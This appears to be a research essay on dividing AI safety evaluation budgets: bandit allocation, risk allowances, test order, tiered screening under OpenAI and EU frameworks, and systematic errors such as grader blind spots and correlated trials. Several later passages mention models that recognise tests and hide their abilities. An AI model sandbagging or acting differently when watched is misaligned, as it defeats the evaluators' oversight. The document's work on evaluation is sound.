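These calculations need priors and harms, which developers may not have. A developer that has only test scores can still work out where the next trial should go. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) solved a version of this problem in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*. The task is to sample a set of options, called arms, and sort them into those whose average is above a threshold and those whose average is below it. They compare this to an exam, which everyone above the pass mark passes. The usual bandit task is to find the best arm or the best few, which they compare to a contest.

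For an AI developer, an arm would be an area of capability, and a sample would be one trial. The developer has *T* trials and a margin ε within which mistakes don't matter. It fails if it misclassifies any area outside that margin. The arms can have different thresholds, so the method suits a developer with one limit for cyber and another for biology.

The algorithm, called APT, works as follows:

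1. Run one trial in every area.
2. For each area, calculate the average score so far and its gap, which is the distance between the average and the threshold, plus ε.
3. Multiply each gap by the square root of the number of trials already run in that area.
4. Run the next trial in the area where this product is smallest, then return to step 2.
5. When the trials run out, classify an area as over its threshold if its average is at or above it.

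The product in step 3 is roughly proportional to the number of standard errors between an area's average and the threshold, so the area with the smallest product has the least certain classification. The algorithm always adds the next trial there, which keeps the products about equal. The number of trials in each area is therefore roughly proportional to 1/gap², the same inverse-square rule that applies to a single score.

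Suppose the developer can run 2,100 trials, and its model's true scores are 20, 10 and 5 percentage points from the thresholds in biology, autonomy and cyber. With ε at zero, the best division is about 100 trials for biology, 400 for autonomy and 1,600 for cyber. A model 20 points over a threshold needs as few trials as one 20 points under it. With ε at 5 points, the best division is more even, at about 210, 580 and 1,310 trials. A margin above zero also keeps an area that is almost exactly on its threshold from using up nearly the whole budget.

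Locatelli and colleagues measure the difficulty of the whole problem by

*H* = Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the true gap in area *i*. They prove that the algorithm's chance of making any mistake falls exponentially with *T*/*H*. They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, even if it knows every gap in advance. In the example, *H* is 525 with ε at zero, and cyber accounts for 400 of that.

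The proof is more useful for dividing a budget than for setting its size. For test results with a variance of 1, the guarantee has *T*/(64*H*) in its exponent, while the limit on what any algorithm can achieve has 3*T*/*H*. A developer that used the guarantee to choose its number of trials could run nearly 200 times as many as the limit implies. But the developer doesn't have to fix the budget in advance and can stop the algorithm at any time, which is useful when a release date moves.

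The method treats every mistake as equally bad and every trial as equally expensive. Missing a Critical biological capability therefore counts the same as wrongly flagging a model for High cyber. Differences in trial cost are easier to add to the method than differences in how bad mistakes are. If a cyber trial costs ten times as much as a biology trial, the developer should keep roughly the same proportions of trials, and cyber will take an even larger share of the money.

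The algorithm also can't stop testing a close case before it has an answer, but a developer can treat the model as over the threshold as a precaution and add safeguards. In the example, doing this for cyber would free about 1,600 trials, enough to more than quadruple the trials for the other two areas. So the closest case should get the most testing only if the developer will act on the result and precautionary safeguards would be expensive.

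### Sharing a single risk allowance

A developer could set one limit on the total risk from its model, then choose the combination of thresholds within that limit that costs least to test. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which a developer then translates into measurable thresholds. They suggest that the units may differ by area, with economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones. A developer would have to convert these into a common unit before it could trade one risk against the other.

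Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance that its model is unsafe in either biology or cyber. That chance is never more than the sum of the two separate chances, so the developer can meet its goal by setting a limit for each area, with the two limits adding up to 1%. The best way to divide the 1% depends on how the cost of testing grows as an area's limit shrinks.

When the developer demands more confidence that a model is under a fixed rate of harm, the cost grows with the logarithm of strictness. Let *a*ᵢ be the allowance for area *i* and *k*ᵢ the cost of cutting the risk there by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. The total cost changes with Σ *k*ᵢ ln(1/*a*ᵢ). Making one allowance slightly larger saves *k*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ per unit, and at the cheapest division this saving is the same in every area. The allowances should therefore be proportional to the unit costs:

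*a*ᵢ ∝ *k*ᵢ.

If biology costs nine times as much to test as cyber, biology gets 0.9% and cyber gets 0.1%.

When the developer instead lowers the rate of harm that it tolerates, the cost is proportional to 1/*a*ᵢ. The saving from a slightly larger allowance is then *k*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ², so the allowances should be proportional to the square roots of the unit costs:

*a*ᵢ ∝ √*k*ᵢ.

The square roots of 9 and 1 are 3 and 1, so biology gets 0.75% and cyber gets 0.25%.

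The next table compares the divisions using invented costs. In the logarithmic case, both areas start with a 5% prior, and cutting it by a factor of *e* costs $9 million in biology and $1 million in cyber. In the inverse case, testing to a tolerated rate of 1% costs $9 million in biology and $1 million in cyber, and halving the rate doubles the cost.

| Biology allowance | Cyber allowance | Total cost, logarithmic | Total cost, inverse |
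|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | $23.0 million | $20 million |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | $19.3 million | $20 million |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | $20.1 million | $16 million |

A developer that doesn't know which kind of cost it faces should probably choose the square-root division. In the logarithmic case, this costs only slightly more than the best division. In the inverse case, it costs a fifth less than dividing evenly, whereas dividing in proportion to cost saves nothing.

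In both cases, the area that is hardest to test gets the loosest threshold. That would be reckless if a biological disaster were far worse than a cyber one and the developer counted only probabilities. The allowance should limit expected harm instead. If a biological disaster counts as nine times as bad as a cyber one, each percentage point of biological risk uses nine points of the allowance. In the logarithmic case, biology still takes nine-tenths of the allowance, but its permitted probability falls to 0.1%, the same as for cyber.

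If an area's prior is already below its allowance, the developer can meet that allowance without testing and give the unused part to other areas. But the developer should fix the weights for harm before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pass a model that failed in one area by deciding afterwards that the area mattered less.

Developers mostly can't do this calculation yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed the policies of 12 developers and scored all of them below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which a developer can't divide into shares.

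### The order of the tests

A developer may also run several tests in sequence and block release if the model fails any of them. Choosing the order well can then save money, because the developer can skip the remaining tests after a failure.

Suppose one test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of blocking release, while another costs $5 million and has a 10% chance. If the developer runs the cheaper test first, it needs the other only 70% of the time:

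$1 million + 0.7 × $5 million = $4.5 million.

In the reverse order, the expected cost is

$5 million + 0.9 × $1 million = $5.9 million.

To find the general rule, compare the two orders for any pair of tests. With costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and blocking probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂, test 1 should go first when

*c*₁/*b*₁ < *c*₂/*b*₂.

The developer should therefore start with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of blocking release, which isn't always the cheaper test. If the $5 million test had a 60% chance of blocking release and the $1 million test only 10%, starting with the expensive one would cost $5.4 million on average, compared with $5.5 million for starting with the cheaper one. The rule assumes that the results are independent. If the same ability makes a model fail several tests, passing one makes the others less likely to block release, so the developer should update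 the probabilities after each result.

Testing in sequence takes longer, but running both tests at once costs $6 million, which is $1.5 million more than running them in the better order. A developer that tests in sequence has to wait for the second test only if the first one passes, which happens 70% of the time. Running both at once is cheaper if avoiding that wait is worth more than about $2.1 million. For a model that brings in $100 million, a delay of only a few days may cost that much.

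Developers often need every result, and then the order of testing saves no money. They need every result when a failure leads to more safeguards and another round of testing, because they have to know which areas need protection. They also need every result when a law or their own policy requires a report on each area. OpenAI, for example, has committed to publishing its capability evaluations for each tracked category when it makes a major deployment. In these cases, the developer should start with the areas where safeguards would take longest to build, so that work on those safeguards can begin early.

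### Tiered evaluation in practice

Companies and regulators already use a rough version of these rules, using cheap tests to decide where to run expensive ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model first takes "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If the model exceeds none of the preset scores, the committee may conclude that it is below the threshold. The committee can also conclude that the model is over the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessment.

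The framework also requires testing only when a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed with safeguards. This fits the rule of equal marginal value quite well. In the six-level example, a developer whose safeguards already covered High biology could skip that test and spend the money on cyber.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has the same two stages. It notes that some tests, such as OpenAI's canary tests for cybersecurity, can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so here it divides its effort between kinds of protection as well as between areas.

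In version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which appears to be the latest, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but its model Astra seems to have reached Critical before the update. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for this. If every such run needs its own documentation, some of the evaluation budget will have to move from release to training.

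Astra also shows how tiers direct money to an open question. OpenAI ran its extra tests in cybersecurity, where the results would determine which safeguards the model needed.

The European Union's tiers give developers less freedom to stop early. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its voluntary code of practice, has developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. Developers choose what triggers these evaluations, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. The evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the code's full standards, but worrying results lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

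But good results don't excuse the developer from a full assessment, which it has to carry out at least once before putting the model on the market. Developers save money mainly by not repeating parts of a previous assessment that still apply. The European Commission's text also allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, so a cheap test can be enough for some parts of the full assessment.

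The code also has developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. These forecasts could serve as priors for dividing a budget, because they indicate which areas are likely to be uncertain at the next release.

### The proportionality paper

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026), officials at the European AI Office and outside researchers explain more fully how to choose between tiers. They apply the EU legal principle that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

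A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the danger, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective with a lower burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and any intrusion into the developer's business or systems. If we plot effectiveness against burden, the necessary evaluations lie along the outer edge of what is possible, and balancing the two means choosing a point on that edge.

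The paper recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, reach the top of the test's scale or suggest a higher risk. Testing continues until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. As an example, the paper compares three ways to test for the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

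HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three benchmarks. It shows the model the parts of the code that contain planted flaws, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of human security experts and covers more stages of an attack. Evaluators can see how far a model gets and why it fails, but they have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation. It gives the strongest statistical evidence and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk.

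The case study compares the methods without giving dollar costs or detection rates, so it can't show where extra evidence stops being worth the money. It does explain why a developer might want all three, because the easy test is useful for models far below the threshold and the demanding ones are useful for models that might be over it.

### Can a cheap screen miss a dangerous model?

When testing is done in tiers, an unsafe model may pass the cheap test and never reach the expensive one. How much this matters depends on the threshold. Suppose a full evaluation costs $5 million and is always right, while a screen costs $100,000 and clears 80% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones. The developer releases any model that the screen clears and fully evaluates the rest. If the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 5%, about 24% of models need the full evaluation, so the expected cost of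 testing is $1.3 million per model instead of $5 million.

The screen saves $3.7 million but lets an unsafe model through once in 2,000 cases. If the harm is $1.9 billion, this adds just under $1 million of expected harm, so the screen is worth using. If the harm is $10 billion, it adds $5 million, and the developer should go straight to the full evaluation. With a benefit of $100 million, the screen breaks even at a threshold of about 1.3%. Stricter thresholds require a screen that misses fewer unsafe models. One that misses only one in 1,000 would be worth using down to a threshold of about 0.13%.

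Defenders of tiered testing can reply that a screen doesn't have to be as accurate as a full evaluation if most of its errors are false alarms, since a false alarm only leads to another test. The developer can therefore make the screen much easier than the real task, as HonestCyberEval does, and set a low score for moving to the next tier. It can also check the screen by fully evaluating some of the models it cleared. OpenAI plans something like this, with periodic deep dives to validate its scalable evaluations.

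This is a good reply when the screen is an easier version of the same dangerous task. It is weaker when a model could do the task in a way the screen doesn't test. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. If such a model learned little about biological weapons in training, a quick quiz of its knowledge would clear it, but it may still help with a weapon by using information it receives during a conversation.

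Campos and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list and examine the serious ones in increasing depth. This testing has its own tiers but belongs to none of the developer's existing thresholds, so a rule that divides the budget among those thresholds will leave it unfunded unless the developer sets money aside separately. Few developers seem to have promised to do this. In the review of 12 companies' policies, most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

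## Does the relation hold when evaluation errors are systematic?

The spending formulas so far assume that each trial is an independent chance to catch an unsafe model. That is reasonable for random error, which averages out, but not for systematic error, which is the same in every trial of a method.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how quickly random error averages out. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much answers vary), and a larger Llama model judged the answers. The verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict across all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Three answers were enough for 95% agreement, and ten for more than 97%.

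But the experiment treated that majority verdict as the truth. If the judge consistently mistook some kind of harmful answer for a refusal, all 20 verdicts would agree and be wrong. This worry is realistic because *RADAR* (2025) describes a bias in which AI judges miss more harmful answers from models in their own family.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that every trial of an evaluation depends on. Evaluators assume that they have considered all the relevant ways a model could do harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Running more trials doesn't test any of these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify them for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm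 that nobody tested.

### A limit on what clean trials can prove

Let the blind-spot probability, *h*, be the chance that a whole method can't detect the danger, however many trials the developer runs. If the method is blind, an unsafe model always gets a clean result. If it isn't, each trial exposes the problem with probability *p*. The chance that an unsafe model gets a clean result is therefore

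*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below *h*. Assume, as before, that safe models always pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is unsafe after a clean result then never falls below

*qh* / (*qh* + 1 − *q*).

In the running example, *q* is 5%. If *h* is also 5% (an invented figure), the limit is 0.0025/0.9525, or about 0.26%. The next table shows how the probability approaches this limit when *p* is 0.1%.

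| Clean trials | Probability unsafe, *h* = 0 | Probability unsafe, *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 0.26% |

The blind spot has little effect at a 1% threshold, where a developer needs about 1,900 clean trials instead of 1,650. But no number of trials with this method is enough to meet a 0.1% threshold. For that, the developer would need a method with a blind-spot probability of at most 1.9%.

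Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general argument behind this limit. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

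Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. In the running example, a long clean record leaves a 5.2% chance that the method is blind. Multiplying this by the 5% prior gives the 0.26% limit.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model implying that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top tier. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the yearly chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion. Even if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument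 would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers found and corrected a gap in its safety case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts, arguing that the upper limit on a collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

The limit applies even though nobody knows *h*, because it depends only on the average of the developer's guesses. A developer that thinks *h* is equally likely to be 1% or 9% faces the same limit as one that is sure it is 5%. Ord and colleagues similarly say that even someone who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

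### Where the money should go

With a blind spot, the best number of trials becomes

*n* = (1/*p*) ln[(1 − *h*)*qCp*/*c*].

If *h* is 5% and *p* is 0.1%, this is only 51 fewer trials than before, however large the harm is. But the blind spot leaves an expected harm of *qhC* that trials cannot remove. The next table assumes a benefit of $100 million and a cost of $1,000 per trial.

| Harm *C* | Threshold *t* | Best spending on trials | Expected gain from testing | Value of cutting *h* from 5% to 4% |
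|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 billion | 5% | $4.5 million | $85 million | $0.9 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $6.2 million | $63 million | $5 million |
| $30 billion | 0.33% | $7.3 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spending on trials still grows slowly with the harm, until the harm reaches about $35 billion and the blind spot makes testing pointless. Without a blind spot, a developer facing a harm of $100 billion would spend $8.5 million on trials and expect to gain about $85 million. If it followed that plan without noticing a 5% blind spot, it would lose about $164 million on average.

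The value of a better method grows much faster. When the harm is $10 billion and the developer has already run the optimal number of trials, another 1,000 would cost $1 million and prevent about $0.6 million of expected harm. Cutting *h* by one percentage point would prevent $5 million of it. A developer with a stricter threshold should therefore put most of any extra money into improving its method or adding a different one.

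At $100 billion, each percentage point is worth ten times as much, or $50 million, but only once *h* is below about 1.7%. Until then the developer holds the model back anyway, so a small improvement in the method is wasted. Extra trials likewise had no value until there were enough of them to change the decision. A developer at this threshold should therefore pay for an improvement in its method only if it is large enough to bring *h* below 1.7%.

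Better methods don't fully replace trials, because a developer that runs no trials learns nothing from even a perfect method. At a 5% threshold, the first thousand trials help far more than a small reduction in *h*.

### Trials that are only partly independent

A blind spot is an extreme kind of shared error. More often, trials overlap in part, because testers write many prompts from one template or give them all to the same grader. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials carry about as much information as

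*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand trials are worth 91 independent ones, ten thousand are worth 99, and no number is worth more than 100.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for sources whose errors are jointly normal. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on this number are often "remarkably low". The value of each added source can fall very quickly, and the total value can level off well below that of perfect information, as it does with a blind spot.

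Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected measured correlations between experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, all given the same five facts, made forecasts with an average correlation of 0.60, which by the formula made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Correlations exceeded 0.8 in studies of sports forecasting and economic modelling. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Clemen and Winkler's result concerns correlated errors, and good forecasters also agree when they are right. Still, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the same surprising result, that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

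For AI benchmarks, Kaur applies the correction within each family of similar prompts. If the correlation within a family is 0.1, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. A suite of 500 prompts in 20 families of 25 is therefore worth about 147 independent prompts. Doubling the suite by writing 20 new families raises that to 294, while doubling it by writing more variations on the old families raises it to only 169.

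Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 test prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per answer, which is the rate users would experience.

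Even a careful correction for correlation between trials can miss a blind spot. In the running example, with *p* at 0.1% and *h* at 5%, the correlation between two trials on an unsafe model is roughly *ph*, or 0.00005. It is this small because even a working method rarely catches anything, so a single trial barely distinguishes it from a blind one. The correction then treats 10,000 trials as about 6,700 independent ones, which would put the probability that the model is unsafe after a clean result at about 0.01%, when the correct figure is 0.26%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation.

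### Correcting and checking the method

If a developer knows how large an error is, it can correct for it. Suppose a grader catches a fraction *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones. The true rate of harm is then

(observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the grader catches 60% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and flags 0.7% of all answers, then about 1% of answers are actually harmful.

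Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives how many samples are enough when evaluators apply this correction to an imperfect probe of the model's internal activity. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between *s* and *f*. The correction works only if the developer measured these rates on the kind of harm it is looking for, because a grader might catch 60% of ordinary harmful answers but none that are in code.

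A developer can check for blind spots directly with a positive control, by running its evaluation method on a model it knows is dangerous. If the method finds nothing, it has a blind spot.

A successful control is stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the target model. Suppose *h* is 5% and the control would reveal 80% of possible blind spots. If the method catches the danger in the control, *h* falls to about 1%, and the limit falls from 0.26% to 0.055%. At a harm of $10 billion, this is worth about $20 million. At $100 billion, it makes testing worthwhile again, with an expected gain of about $33 million before the cost of the control. If the control would reveal only half of the blind spots, *h* falls only to 2.6%, which is still too high to meet a 0.1% threshold.

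The control is least reliable when the target model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Kaur points out that in that case, a method's success on a reference model overstates how well it would work on the target. A control also doesn't show how often the method flags safe models, so the developer has to measure that separately.

### Safety margins

A developer can leave room for the error instead of measuring it. Suppose its testers have never underestimated a model's true score by more than ten points. The developer could then set its trigger ten points below the real threshold and still act in time, though it would sometimes restrict a model that hasn't reached that threshold. Such a margin works well when the error is limited in size.

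A safety margin is less useful against a blind spot. A developer whose real threshold is 1%, and whose calculations leave out the 5% blind spot, would calculate a 1% risk after 1,650 clean trials, when the actual risk is 1.2%. With a fivefold margin, it would continue until the calculated risk is 0.2%, which takes about 3,270 trials and brings the actual risk to 0.45%, well under the threshold. If the real threshold is instead 0.1% and the margin is tenfold, the calculated risk after about 6,260 clean trials is 0.01%, but the actual risk is 0.27%, nearly three times the threshold. A larger margin would add trials without bringing the actual risk under the threshold.

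Ord and colleagues argue that conservative estimates aren't enough when the stakes are high, because they still rely on the same theory, model and calculations. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15. Even a 50% margin above their highest figure would have been too small. To choose an adequate margin, they would have needed to know roughly how much the missing reaction would add.

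### A different method

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, shows how a different method can succeed where repeating the first one would fail. Searchers first listened for the aircraft's underwater beacons and found nothing. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), by Stone and colleagues, the wreck lay in an area that the listening search had covered thoroughly, but both beacons had probably failed, so more listening would probably not have helped. The 2011 search began at the centre of a probability map that allowed for failed beacons, and quickly found the wreck. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), Welsh notes that this search also used different technology. The searchers wouldn't have found the aircraft if they had ruled out the area because it had already been covered.

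Stone and colleagues gave the investigators two maps, one for working beacons and one for failed beacons. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concludes that a single map combining both possibilities would have been better. For an AI developer, this means including the blind spot in the probability it compares with its threshold, rather than mentioning the blind spot only as a caveat.

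Adding a second method with its own 5% blind spot lowers the limit from 0.26% to about 0.013% if the two blind spots are independent, because they then overlap only 0.25% of the time. Even a second method with a 20% blind spot would lower the limit to about 0.05%.

Independence between the two methods is difficult to ensure. Suppose each method has a total blind spot of 5%, including cases where a common cause makes both blind at once. The next table shows the result for several probabilities of the common cause when the developer runs enough trials to remove random error. It excludes the cost of testing.

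| Probability of common cause | Both methods blind | Lowest achievable risk | Expected gain, *C* = $10 billion | Expected gain, *C* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.013% | $94 million | $83 million |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.06% | $89 million | $37 million |
| 2% | 2.1% | 0.11% | $85 million | 0 (hold back) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.26% | $70 million | 0 (hold back) |

With a common cause of just 2%, the second method is still worth about $15 million to the developer with the 1% threshold, but nothing to the developer with the 0.1% threshold. So a developer with a stricter threshold should pay more for a second method that is independent of the first, and less for one that resembles it.

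A model that behaves differently when it notices a test would be an especially damaging common cause of errors. Kaur argues that if one such strategy drives all the results, every source of evidence passes through the same bottleneck, which limits what the sources can reveal even when combined. Two teams that question the model in different ways could then have mostly the same blind spots. A test of the model's internal activity might share fewer of them, although that would need checking too.

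The safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of separate arguments, each covering a case where the one before it fails. The first is that the black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge and so would not be dangerous. The third is that if they could shed it, either they would absorb the Earth too slowly to matter or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any single argument, though they don't think it settles the matter.

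*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared adding experts with adding methods as ways to improve people's estimates of correlations. Accuracy generally improved much more from adding experts, with diminishing returns to both. The result may not carry over to AI testing, where a tool's technical limitation can cause every expert who uses it to fail. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect much from several tests designed by one team with one idea of the danger.

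### Errors that overstate the risk

Systematic errors can also make a safe model look dangerous, as when a grader counts harmless chemistry as weapons advice. If there is a probability *b* that the method flags every model, safe or not, the developer loses (1 − *q*)*bB* in expected benefit. In the running example, each percentage point of *b* costs about $1 million, whether the harm is $10 billion or $100 billion.

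When a developer tightens its threshold because the harm has grown, it should therefore spend more on reducing errors that hide danger than on reducing errors that exaggerate it. At a harm of $10 billion, improving *h* by one percentage point is worth about five times as much as improving *b* by the same amount. False alarms are also easier to investigate than missed dangers, because testers can read the answer that raised the alarm, while a clean result leaves them nothing to examine.

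Overstatement matters more for a developer that would deploy without testing. If *b* is 5%, even a method that always flags unsafe models can raise the probability of danger from 5% to at most about 51%, however many trials raise an alarm. That probability is high enough to stop a release at any threshold in the running example, but it may not persuade anyone outside the testing team.

When a report's risk estimate is close to zero, doubt about the report raises the overall estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, uncertainty about a method may be as likely to lower the estimated risk as to raise it.

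### Can more trials still expose the problem?

An apparent blind spot may just be a very low detection rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt can show no failures in a few samples and still have some chance of producing one. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a test with three answers per prompt found no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models. With more samples per prompt, the estimated failure rates kept shifting before they stabilised. A developer that blamed every clean result on a blind spot might give up on a method that only needed more trials.

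Suppose that in the 5% of cases where the method seems blind, each trial actually has a one-in-100,000 chance of exposing the danger. The risk would then stay near the 0.26% limit for many trials but eventually fall below it, reaching 0.1% after about 97,000 clean trials. Those trials would cost $97 million at $1,000 each, more than the developer could gain from releasing the model, but only $97,000 at $1 each, which is clearly worth paying. More trials are therefore a sensible response to suspected blind spots in cheap automated tests, but not in long tests of AI agents.

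This works only if the test includes the dangerous situation often enough. Srivastava considers a model that is harmful only under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use, such as a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. If the expected number of times the condition appears across all the tests is at most one sixth, any estimate of the risk can be wrong by at least about a fifth of the extra harm the condition causes in use. The model of capability tests by Bova and colleagues has a similar limit. If no test covers dangers above a certain level, the estimate of a system's danger can't rise past that level, however sensitive the other tests are.

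More trials can also reveal that a method has stopped working, if a working method would sometimes flag even a safe model. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion, because it may indicate systemic failure. One of their examples is cryptography, which relies on repeatedly testing whether large numbers are prime. When they allowed for systemic failure, they found that some analyses had underestimated the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

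The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a working method flags 1% of trials on an unsafe model and 0.5% on a safe one, while a broken method flags nothing. With *q* and *h* both at 5%, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 1.9% after 350 clean trials, then starts to rise. After 1,000 clean trials it is back up to 4.5%, because by then the method is probably broken. If the developer instead sees five flags in 1,000 trials, the probability is about 1.1%, because the flags show that the method works and their rate is what a safe model would produce.

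This is the best argument for running more trials, but it depends on flags that the safe model in the running example never produces. A safe model may show no warning signs of a rare and catastrophic ability, so a clean record looks the same whether or not the method works. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters. An AI developer could similarly include easier versions of the dangerous task that even a safe model should sometimes complete. If the model completes none of them, the developer should repair the method before paying for more trials.

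## How large are the systematic errors in AI evaluations?

The 5% blind spot in the running example is invented, and developers rarely publish the information needed to estimate a real one. But researchers have measured several errors that could cause blind spots, and some are very large. Most of these errors make a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

### Elicitation and test set-up

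A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and it controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's Astra on the games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

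Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so the developer didn't need a bigger budget to correct this error. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher figure is more relevant to a safety decision, since users are likely to have those features.

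OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

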